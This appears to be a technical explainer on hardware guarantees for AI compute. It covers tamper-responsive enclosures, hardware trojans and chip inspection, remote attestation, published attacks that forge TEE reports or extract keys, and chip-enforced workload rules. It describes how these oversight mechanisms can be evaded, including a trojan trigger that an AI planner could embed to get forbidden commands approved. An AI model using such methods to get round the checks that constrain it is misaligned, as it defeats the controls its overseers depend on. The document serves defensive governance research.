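Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, received a FIPS certificate in July 2026. The certificate is at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia with the validation. At that level, a device has to show signs of tampering if someone tampers with it, but it doesn't have to react.

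### Heat and repairs

An enclosure like those at Level 4 would need major changes to hold AI accelerators, partly because of the heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. At 1,200 watts, a wall that adds 0.01 degrees Celsius per watt makes the chip 12 degrees hotter.

The wall can also go around the cooling parts, but then the heat has to get through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through a metal foam that has no straight path from one side to the other, while a radio sensor checks that nobody has changed the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier, or the coolant could circulate only inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall.

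Repairs are the other problem, because it would be safest never to reopen an enclosure. Suppose each of the 72 accelerators in an Nvidia NVL72 rack has a 2% chance of failing in a year (an illustrative figure). The probability that all 72 survive the year is 0.98⁷², or about 23%. With four spares, the rack has about a 98% chance of ending the year with at least 72 working accelerators. But after four years about six will probably have failed, which is more than the spares can replace.

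The four spares would raise the number of accelerators by almost 6%. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would typically accept an extra cost of 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. Spares also suit some networks better than others. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through central switches, so the rest can work around a failed one. Google's chips are connected in a grid, where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

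Smaller enclosures would need fewer spares, but a large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. The largest would enclose the whole data centre. An attacker who gets into a large enclosure can reach every accelerator in it, though, and a larger surface has more places for a flaw. An enclosure the size of a chip would probably force attackers to use advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can alter the chip's circuits. The builder could put chip-sized enclosures inside a larger one to make it harder to bring such tools close enough.

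### Breaking one device or all of them

According to Petrie and Aarne, somebody has broken an older IBM coprocessor, but nobody had publicly broken the IBM and Private Machines devices they counted in 2025. This is weak evidence that the devices resist tampering well, because both companies publish little about their protections and an intelligence agency that got into one would have good reason to keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

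The secrecy of existing enclosures is also a problem for FlexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) want a fully open design that rival states could inspect and that would still resist their tampering. Existing enclosures don't show that an open design can do this.

The damage from a successful attack depends on how many devices it affects:

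| Weakness | Access the attacker needs | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| A design flaw in a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) | Often only the ability to run software on the machine | Every device with the flaw, until its maker repairs it |
| A start-up check that fails when the voltage changes | The device itself, and equipment to disturb its power supply | One at a time |
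| Readable signals inside a chip | An open enclosure and laboratory instruments | One, unless others share its key |
| Firmware that unlocks many accelerators | One careless or disloyal employee | Every device that relies on the same firmware |

If each device has its own key, breaking one device does not break the others. Suppose a team wants to free 10,000 accelerators from their rules. It spends $5 million learning to extract a key from an enclosure, then $20,000 on each device it opens. With unique keys, the total cost is $5 million + 10,000 × $20,000, or $205 million. With a shared key, the team opens one device and copies the key, for a total of about $5.02 million. The manufacturer could also cancel a stolen unique key, whereas cancelling a shared key would disable every honest customer's device.

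Unique keys don't help against a design flaw, because an attacker who can bypass the check doesn't need the key. They also protect less when devices share temporary keys. In FlexHEG, each accelerator's guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data with a single temporary key and gives that key to every recipient. An attacker who breaks one recipient can read the messages other accelerators send it and forge messages that appear to come from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could make forgery harder by occasionally signing a summary of their recent messages with their own permanent keys.

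Unique keys prevent a thief who has opened one vehicle's controller from controlling the rest of the fleet, but they don't make that vehicle any safer.

### Could a proof cover every attack?

Tegmark and Omohundro called in 2023 for hardware with a proof that it detects every physically possible attack. Such a proof would have to show that the keys disappear in time. For an attack *a*, let *D*(*a*) be the time until the sensors react, *E* the time it takes to erase the keys, and *R*(*a*) the time until the attacker could read them. The device is safe from every attack in a set *A* if, for each *a* in *A*,

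*D*(*a*) + *E* < *R*(*a*).

For the drill, *R* is at least 0.5 seconds. If the sensors react within 0.005 seconds and erasure takes 0.001, the inequality holds easily. The calculation about the mesh supplies part of the proof, because it shows that every round hole of at least 0.3 millimetres cuts a trace. The rest depends on further premises:

- The mesh covers every way in, including the places where pipes and cables pass through the wall.
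- Nobody has a tool that can get through a smaller hole.
- The circuit notices every cut, and current can't flow around it.
- The sensors and battery work at every temperature and voltage the attacker can produce.
- Erased memory leaves nothing that an instrument can recover.
- Nobody can read the keys from outside, for example from radio waves or changes in power consumption.

Ordinary hardware verification can handle some of this. The circuit that erases the keys is small and digital, so a builder could prove that it always starts erasing within a fixed number of clock ticks after a trace breaks. The processor timing leaks discussed earlier also have a formal model, but it covers what an attacker can learn by observing a chip, not what happens when he alters it.

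The hard part is defining the set *A*. A proof is possible if *A* contains only drills, but it wouldn't cover lasers. If *A* contains every physically possible attack, the proof must bound *R*(*a*) for all of them, including attacks with tools that nobody has invented. This is Dickson's objection about physics again, and Omohundro's reply helps only in part. A designer can choose an enclosure that is easy to reason about, and anything solid must pass through its wall before touching the chip. But a scanner can work through the wall without touching anything, so excluding it takes a separate argument about what signals can escape.

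A more realistic goal is a proof of protection against a stated list of tools within stated limits, such as holes above a certain size and voltages within a certain range. The assurance case would then declare anything outside the list an accepted risk or assign somebody to watch for it. When a new tool appeared, engineers would know which premise to check, but devices already in use might have no defence against it.

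### False alarms and sabotage

A proof that a device detects every attack is useful only together with a limit on false alarms, because a device that constantly erased its keys would also satisfy it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, which avoids a single point of failure, but each added sensor also adds false alarms. If an enclosure has ten sensors and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the enclosure gives one about every 100 years. A company with 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators would then lose about 1,000 of them a year if each alarm destroyed a chip. After four years it would have lost about 4% of its accelerators, and replacing them would cost more than the 1–2% that developers might typically accept.

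The builder could require two sensors to agree, as industrial safety systems often do. That would remove most false alarms from faulty sensors. But a drill in one corner may disturb only one sensor, so the device would ignore it. Requiring agreement also doesn't prevent false alarms when one event affects every sensor, such as an earthquake or a cooling failure.

As with self-disabling nuclear weapons, an enemy who can't steal the accelerators might deliberately trigger the alarm to destroy them. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the self-destruction mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This prevents an intruder from sending a self-destruct command, but the sensors still react to their surroundings. Computers on a network control much of a data centre's cooling, and an intruder who shut it down might be able to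 set off temperature sensors throughout the building.

The designer could set the temperature limit well above the point at which an overheating accelerator turns itself off, but an attacker could then heat the device up to that limit without setting off the alarm. Alternatively, the device could destroy the chip only when the mesh breaks, and erase the keys for any other alarm. After a false temperature alarm, the manufacturer could inspect the device and install new keys, so the owner would lose the accelerator for a few weeks instead of permanently.

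## Trusting the factory that made the chip

A tamper-responsive enclosure protects the checker only after it is sealed. If an attacker altered the chip before then, the enclosure protects the altered chip. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that adds a function, removes one or makes the chip less reliable. Many trojans have two parts: a payload, which does the damage, and a trigger, which keeps the payload inactive until the attacker wants to use it.

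The payload could make the vehicle's checker accept a proof it should reject, and the trigger could be a particular 64-bit number inside the proof. The AI planner writes the proofs, so a planner that knew the number could include it at any time. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

### Where a trojan can enter

Most companies that design chips don't own a factory. They buy parts of the design from other firms, use software to turn the full design into a layout, and send the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for many customers. The foundry turns the file into masks, which it uses to project the circuit's pattern onto silicon.

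| Stage | What an attacker could do | Does a proof about the final circuit design help? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | Hide extra logic in a ready-made part | Yes, if the specification rules out the extra behaviour |
| Design tools | Alter the circuit while translating it into a layout | Yes, if the proof covers what the tools produced |
| Foundry | Change the layout file, the masks or the manufacturing process | No |
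| Packaging and delivery | Replace the chip with a copy | No |

Even when a processor has been verified, the proof covers only a description of its circuit. Suppose the proof checker's accept-or-reject signal passes through a buffer, a tiny circuit that repeats its input. If someone at the foundry replaces the buffer with an inverter, which reverses its input, the chip will accept invalid proofs and reject valid ones. The proof about the processor is still correct for the original design, but it doesn't apply to the altered chip.

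### What researchers have demonstrated

The first test with an invalid proof would expose that swap. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a trojan that is much harder to find. They added it in empty space in the finished layout of an open-source processor, then had the chip manufactured.

A2's analogue trigger collects a little electric charge each time a certain wire switches, and the charge leaks away unless the wire switches very often. A varied set of ordinary programs didn't set it off, but a program written for the purpose did, and then gained the privileges of an operating system. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 degrees Celsius.

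The trojan can be as small as one gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit, and it took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. A digital version of the same trigger needed 91 cells, the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a chip. Ordinary design verification treats every wire as a zero or a one, so it would miss the slowly growing charge even if it were run on the altered layout.

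*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how to alter a chip by changing only its dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers put into silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants in a transistor can fix its output permanently, while the wiring and the visible shapes stay the same.

They applied this to the design of a random number generator in Intel processors. The altered version fixes most of the generator's internal state, so its 128-bit output depends on only 32 random bits. The output still passes a standard set of statistical tests, and the chip passes its built-in self-test. But anyone who knows the fixed part has only about 4.3 billion keys to try, which takes around four seconds at a billion a second. If the vehicle's sensors used such keys, an attacker could forge their signed readings.

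Yang and colleagues point out that dopant changes can only modify existing circuits, which makes it difficult for an attacker to build a complicated trigger. Without such a trigger, ordinary testing is more likely to reveal the trojan.

### Claims of trojans in use

Becker and colleagues said in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real hardware trojan, and in the journal version, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), they still knew of no reported case. The best-known public claims are weak or disputed. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip with military customers, after finding an undocumented key that unlocked protected functions. The manufacturer denied building in a way around its customers' security, and some outside engineers thought the key belonged to a leftover test feature.

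In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported, citing mostly unnamed sources, that Chinese agents had hidden tiny extra chips on server boards made for Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and the magazine didn't produce an altered board for outsiders to examine.

There is better evidence of tampering during delivery. An internal document of the US National Security Agency, published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending it on to the customer. Adding implants to finished equipment is different from altering a chip's circuits at the foundry.

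The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because few buyers take a chip apart to look for one. Trojans may still be rare, because attackers often have easier methods. The Triton attackers, for example, took over safety controllers with software alone.

### Comparing chips with their design files

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find small changes in real chips. They used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean smaller features. Nobody can insert a trojan into a finished chip, so one team altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. The other team had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

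The inspectors removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the files. Each chip had ten changes. Four were working cells where the file showed only filler, and six were different cells from the ones in the file. The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, many of them caused by dust or debris.

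Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their method compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in each cell, with the average across up to 50 cells of the same type. The table gives both sets of results for the replaced cells.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
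|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, but on the 65-nanometre chip it mistook bright spots in the pictures for vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, because they fail for different reasons.

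These scores come from changes at random positions, but a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared cell types that have the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, and one pair each at 40 and 90. The closest pair at 65 nanometres was nearly identical. Most of the look-alikes are opposites, such as a buffer and an inverter, so the swap in the vehicle's checker might be invisible. A sharper microscope wouldn't help much if the visible patterns are the same. Special imaging can reveal dopants, but it is difficult and expensive across a whole chip.

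To show the danger, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, another open-source processor. The backdoor takes three swaps in a 65-nanometre process or two in a 28-nanometre one, and makes the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured it. It has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it, and hiding it better would take many more swaps.

Inspectors can also search the circuit design for suspicious patterns, for example in blocks bought from other companies. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted trojan-like patterns in designs of realistic size, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. A clean result from such a detector is therefore a poor substitute for a proof about the block.

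### Inspecting a random sample

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so a buyer can inspect only some of a delivery. The calculation is the same as for broken seals. If 1% of a large delivery is altered, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 5% chance of containing no altered ones (0.99³⁰⁰). If only one chip in 1,000 is altered, the buyer has to inspect about 3,000 for the same confidence. With 1% altered and 300 inspected, the chance of missing the problem rises to about 22% if inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine. If the attacker used only look-alike cells, that chance is close to 100% however many chips the inspectors examine.

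The main drawback is the time inspection takes. Photographing the 90-nanometre chip took about 34 hours, so one microscope running continuously would need 14 months to photograph 300 similar chips. Seven microscopes would finish in about two months, which makes the method feasible for a small checker chip. AI accelerators are too large for it. The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours for an inspected area of just under one square millimetre, and Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. With the same equipment, one H100 would take about three and a half years, even before allowing for its much smaller features.

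To find a change to the masks, the buyer may need to inspect only one or two chips carefully, rather than 300, because the change appears in every chip made with those masks. A large sample helps catch someone who alters only part of a delivery, for example by swapping chips in transit. The buyer should choose the sample after the chips arrive, because a supplier who knew which chips would be inspected could make sure that those were good. Even then, the buyer learns little from sampling about the single chip in a particular vehicle.

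### Designs that are easier to inspect

Dorschel and colleagues recommend leaving look-alike cells out of the design. An attacker can still use them, but each would then replace a cell that looks different, so the picture would no longer match the file. At 28 nanometres, excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs increased the chip's area by 0.013%, its power use by 0.022% and its signal delays by 0.047%. Finding such pairs needs to be done only once for each library of cells. Once the pictures exist, it takes up to about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of an analyst's time. Dorschel and colleagues also want manufacturers to create libraries in which no two cell types share a via pattern.

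The vehicle's builder could also choose an older chip generation with larger features, since the checker doesn't need a fast chip. At 90 nanometres, the builder would have to avoid only one identical pair. Changes to dopants would remain a risk. Inspectors might spot a trojan like A2 as an added cell, because it occupies space that should hold filler, but the 2023 experiment planted only ordinary cells.

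Inspection can only show whether a chip matches its design file, so if the design is secret, the buyer has to trust the designer. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose publishing the design of their guarantee processor, so that anyone can analyse it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. However, Yang and colleagues note that a public specification also makes it easier for an attacker at the foundry to find the right wires. Publication is still worthwhile if the buyer inspects chips, but otherwise it mainly helps the attacker.

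The checker could also run on an FPGA, whose circuit the user configures after manufacture, so the foundry doesn't know where on the chip the checker's verdict will be. Petrie and Aarne add that an FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect, and that users can switch between configurations that implement the same logic, which makes many trojans impractical. However, a trojan in the part that loads the configuration could still alter the checker. FPGAs are also usually slower and larger than single-purpose chips, though that could be acceptable for a checker of short proofs.

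A buyer should take cheaper precautions before paying for microscopes. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting the design file from alteration on its way to the foundry, limiting who can access it, recording every change, and testing the finished chips electrically.

### Chips from rival makers

A buyer can also install several checkers from different manufacturers, give them the same proof and compare their answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors that vote. The voting rule determines what one bad chip can do. Suppose each chip independently has a 5% chance of containing a trojan (an illustrative figure), and that the same attacker controls any trojans.

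| Rule | Chance that the attacker can get a forbidden command approved | Chance that the attacker can block permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| One chip decides | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | about 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring all three to approve gives the best protection against forbidden commands, but it lets any one manufacturer stop the machine. This is probably the right choice for the vehicle, which can safely stand still. The owner of a billion-dollar data centre might prefer to require only two approvals.

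A trojan in the part that counts the checkers' votes would defeat the scheme. The builder can avoid using a voting chip by putting three switches in series on the motor's power line, one for each checker, so that current flows only when all three are closed. For a two-out-of-three rule, she can use three parallel branches, each with two switches in series for a different pair of checkers. The switches can be relays, which are large enough to open and examine.

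Three small checkers cost little compared with a vehicle, but the builder has to make sure they are independent. If all three manufacturers bought the same design block, one trojan in it could control every vote. The checkers should also run different checking programs.

### Why rival states might share a checker

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they train AI models, and one of them makes all the checkers. The other has reason to refuse them, because a hidden function could spy on its data centres or shut them down, and a secret flaw could let the manufacturing state evade the limits on its own chips. The first state would have the same objections if its rival made the checkers. Petrie and Aarne think there may be no outside body that both states would trust to look deeply into their AI programmes.

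Fitting each accelerator with one checker from each rival state, and letting it run only if both approve, would solve part of this problem. Neither state could then evade the limits just by putting a trojan in its own checker, because the other's checker would still block the accelerator. But either state could halt the other's accelerators. Adding a third checker from a neutral country and requiring any two approvals would remove that power, as long as the neutral manufacturer didn't side with one of them.

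Alternatively, the states could use a single open design and both monitor the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that outsiders can check whether the lists match. If an attacker secretly swapped in a different checker after production, its key would be on neither list unless the attacker had copied a genuine key. Each state would also inspect its own random sample of chips in its own laboratory, so neither would have to trust the other's results. A state could still build another factory to make accelerators without checkers.

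## Proving remotely that a device runs the right checker

A genuine chip in a sealed enclosure can still run the wrong program. Suppose the warehouse's insurer, in another city, charges less if the vehicle runs the proof checker. The warehouse could install the checker for an inspection and replace it the next day. Remote attestation lets the insurer check over a network, at any time, which programs the vehicle has loaded.

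### How remote attestation works

The method relies on a hash function *H*, which turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.
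2. When the vehicle starts, a small program in permanent memory runs first. It computes the hash of the next program, called a measurement, and records it before running that program. Each program does the same for the one after it.
3. The chip keeps the record in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend it, by the rule: new value = *H*(old value, new measurement).
4. The insurer sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
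5. The chip signs the challenge together with the register's value and sends back the result.
6. The insurer's computer, the verifier, checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge. It then looks for the value on a list of accepted ones.

Suppose the vehicle loads a start-up program, the checker and the contract, with measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. If the register begins at 0, it ends at

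*H*(*H*(*H*(0, *m*₁), *m*₂), *m*₃).

If the warehouse replaces the checker, *m*₂ changes, and so does the final value. The replacement can extend the register further, but finding a measurement that leads back to an accepted value is impractical. It can't hide its own measurement, because the start-up program recorded that measurement before running the replacement. The fresh challenge stops the warehouse from reusing a good reply recorded before the swap.

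If the insurer accepts two start-up programs, three checkers and four contracts, there are 24 acceptable final values. If the vehicle sends its individual measurements along with the signed value, the verifier can repeat the hashing to confirm that they produce that value, and then needs a list of only nine acceptable measurements.

Many computers keep this register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). The travel contract also depends on remote attestation. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the family and the agency each use it to check the Airlock's software before signing, so it doesn't matter to them who hosts the Airlock.

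### What a valid reply shows

A valid reply shows that someone with the device's key signed an accepted value after the verifier chose the challenge. To conclude that the vehicle loaded the right checker, the insurer must also assume that only the chip can use the key and that its measurements are accurate. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking such replies, explicitly assumes that nobody can make the hardware sign false measurements.

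The reply leaves other questions open:

| What could be wrong | Why the reply still passes | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The checker has a soundness bug | The list contains the hash of the faulty version | A proof that the checker is correct |
| The motor takes commands from a second controller | The register covers programs, not wires | Sealing the checker and motor into one unit |
| Somebody altered the checker in memory after start-up | The register still holds the original measurement | Program memory that nobody can change while the device runs |
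| Somebody changed a setting that the chip doesn't measure | The register has no record of it | Measuring the settings as well |
| Somebody copied the key | The signature is valid | Protecting the key, and cancelling it after a theft |

For example, the warehouse could take the controller out of the vehicle, leave it running on a shelf, and fit an ordinary one in its place. The old controller would still answer every challenge correctly. Repeating the challenge also doesn't detect changes made in memory after start-up. The Triton malware altered safety controllers in memory, so a measurement taken at their last start-up would have looked normal.

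### Trusted execution environments

Data-centre computers run other people's software, so their processors often offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area for one customer's program. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. They encrypt the program's memory, keep the operating system out, and sign reports about what the program loaded. The security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that a TEE lets one company run a chip while another secures it.

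Nvidia extends this protection to its AI accelerators under the name confidential computing. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), each H100 contains its own key and starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. But the feature also requires a main processor with a TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same dependence in the next generation, where the verifier checks an Intel report and one from the accelerator. If someone can forge the Intel report, the accelerator's report proves little about the computer as a whole.

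### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than 50 euros | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Less than 1,000 dollars | SGX with DDR4 memory | Theft of the key that signs reports |
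| TEE.fail | Less than 1,000 dollars | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with the newer DDR5 memory | Forged Intel reports, and theft of keys from programs on AMD processors |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university that helped develop the first attack, reports its cost, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports the cost of the second. All three attacks require physical access to the server. Schneier adds that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, but a machine's owner already has that.

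The shared weakness is deterministic memory encryption. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An eavesdropper can't read the text directly but can see when a value recurs, which can be enough to work out a secret. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, the makers gave this up on servers to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

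Earlier work had put the price of this kind of equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Intel's system rated their target machine as fully trusted and up to date, but they still extracted the key its Intel processor uses to certify its reports. With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer.

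They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, then passed Nvidia's checks while running without TEE protection. The attackers didn't have to break Nvidia's own keys.

In another test they attacked Secret, a blockchain whose nodes all hold the same master key. Extracting one node's private key was enough to obtain the master key, and with it the whole network's confidential data.

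### The makers' response and the attacks of 2026

Intel said that its memory encryption isn't meant to protect against Battering RAM and WireTap, and that it wouldn't list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. Its position didn't change after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

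Both companies had published these limits years earlier. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what such enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection fits how people use them. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain projects admit any computer with a valid report, wherever it is, and rely on the TEE so that they don't have to trust the computer's operator.

The makers can't easily fix the weakness in existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, could replace the encryption. Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Makers do sometimes address attacks they consider out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*,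 the company released updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack that was also outside its threat model.

A new attack in 2026 needed no physical access. AMD gives each version of its security firmware a separate signing key, which the chip derives by hashing a secret seed repeatedly. Newer versions use fewer hashes, so if version 10 used 245, for example, version 11 would use 244. Someone who steals version 10's secret can't run the hash backwards to get version 11's, so a customer can require a version in which AMD has fixed the flaw.

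The scheme fails if an attacker obtains the seed itself. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes obtaining it with software alone on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with the seed can forge a report for any firmware version, including fully patched ones. To carry out the attack, the attacker needs complete control of the host computer, including the ability to install old firmware.

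AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack begins with a flaw that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says firmware has blocked that first step since 2021. This is a poor answer when the attacker owns the computer, because he can reinstall the old firmware. The separate keys were supposed to make the computer safe to trust even then.

Ordinary flaws are easier to deal with. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that lets an administrator interfere with protected programs on some recent processors. AMD provides updates that fix it, and after some of the updates, a customer can check the signed report to confirm that the fix is installed. The check is reliable only while the signing key is secret.

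### When the owner is the adversary

A cloud customer who uses a TEE usually trusts the cloud company not to open its servers. Rezabek and colleagues think this is reasonable, because the company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering.

That argument doesn't apply to a company or state that has promised to limit its own AI training. It owns the building, employs the technicians, has years to work on the machines and gains from breaking the rule. Equipment that costs 1,000 dollars is far cheaper than a single AI accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore recommends stating which adversary a device must withstand. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly attack the software, and existing protections can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also attack selected devices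 physically.

The vehicle's checker is easier to protect than an AI server. If its program, data and key all fit inside one chip, an attacker has no memory module to attach an interposer to. The same is true of a small guarantee processor beside an accelerator. The attacker would have to open the chip or measure its emissions, which takes more skill and equipment. But the accelerator's own data may still pass through main memory.

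### Protecting the machine or checking its location

Engineers could put the processor and its memory inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, so that fitting an interposer would erase the keys. Such an enclosure has the heat and repair problems described earlier.

A cheaper response is to accept reports only from machines in guarded buildings. Ordinary attestation shows what a computer runs but not where it is. Rezabek and colleagues link the processor's report to a report from the computer's TPM, which the cloud company certifies. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique number, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the report. This adds about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who extracts a key from his own machine can't pose as the organisation, because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to his processor's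 number.

Both schemes assume that nobody attacks the machines inside the guarded building. If the organisation that signs the certificate is also the one bound by the rule, the certificate gives no more assurance than its promise. An inspector would have to sign instead, and then make sure that nobody moved the machine, for example with seals and cameras.

The verifier can also time the reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds comes from within 300 kilometres. However, this locates only whoever holds the key, and a thief can answer from the expected place with a copied key.

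### Revoking stolen keys

When somebody steals a key, the manufacturer can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers then reject anything signed with that key. Sakurai points out that somebody must first report the theft to the manufacturer, which may take time to act. His scheme therefore lets the organisation keep its own list and withdraw a machine immediately.

Detecting the theft is harder. A copied key produces valid signatures, and the machine in the TEE.fail experiment still had its trusted status. One way to detect a copy is to include in each reply a count of the device's earlier replies. If the original and the copy both answer, two different replies will have the same count. This can catch an outside thief, but an owner who copied his own device's key would unplug the original so that only the copy answered.

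When the flaw is in a processor's design, revocation also affects honest owners. Anyone who wanted to be safe from Shen and Qin's attack would have to reject every Milan processor. Revoking a device's key also doesn't stop the device from working. The insurer can cancel the warehouse's discount, but the vehicle keeps driving unless something else it needs depends on a valid key.

### Measuring from outside and inspecting

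Measurements taken outside the devices can expose a forged report. Suppose a company declares 1,000 accelerators that use 700 watts each, or 700 kilowatts in total. If an inspector's meter on the power line shows 1,000 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment don't explain the difference, the extra 300 kilowatts could power more than 400 undeclared accelerators.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines physical measurements of AI chips with rerunning part of the declared work. If measurements were the only check, an operator could cheat by declaring a harmless task and exaggerating how much computing it needs. Rerunning the task can expose this, but even an honest operator's results may be hard to reproduce, because they can depend on the exact hardware and on random variation in how it behaves.

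For the vehicle, a speed camera in the aisle would do the same job. If it records 2.5 metres per second when the checker has approved nothing above 2, the motor is either receiving commands that bypass the checker or not following the approved ones. The camera needs no key and doesn't depend on the checker's software, but it measures only speed, and only in one aisle.

An inspector on site can trace the wires from the checker to the motor and connect directly to the sealed controller, which rules out a substitute kept elsewhere. But the owner can remove an interposer before the visit, and the machine may show no sign that the key has already been copied. If the design allows it, the inspector should have the device create a new key during the visit, which makes earlier copies useless. A key derived from a seed permanently built into the chip can't be replaced, so the owner would need a new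 chip after a suspected key theft.

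## Making AI chips run only approved workloads

The warehouse vehicle's checker controls one motor, but it doesn't control the data-centre chips that run the AI planner. The planner's operator could use those chips to train a model that breaks into other people's computers. Remote attestation can show which programs a chip has loaded, but it doesn't stop the chip from running others. To prevent that, a builder needs a rule that a small device can check, and a way to stop the chip when a workload breaks the rule.

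### Which rules a chip could enforce

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists the main rules a chip could enforce and mostly follows those ratings.

| Rule | What the device checks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Run only signed code | A digital signature | In use for firmware, but not for customers' own programs |
| Run only with a current licence | A signature, and a clock or counter | Needs research to withstand strong attackers |
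| Run only in certain places | How fast the chip answers servers at known positions | Near-term, using software |
| Exchange data only with approved chips | Which chips hold the decryption keys | Speculative as a limit built into chips |
| Stay below a total number of operations | A count across every chip that contributed | Needs research |
| Run only safe models | Nobody has an accepted specification | None |

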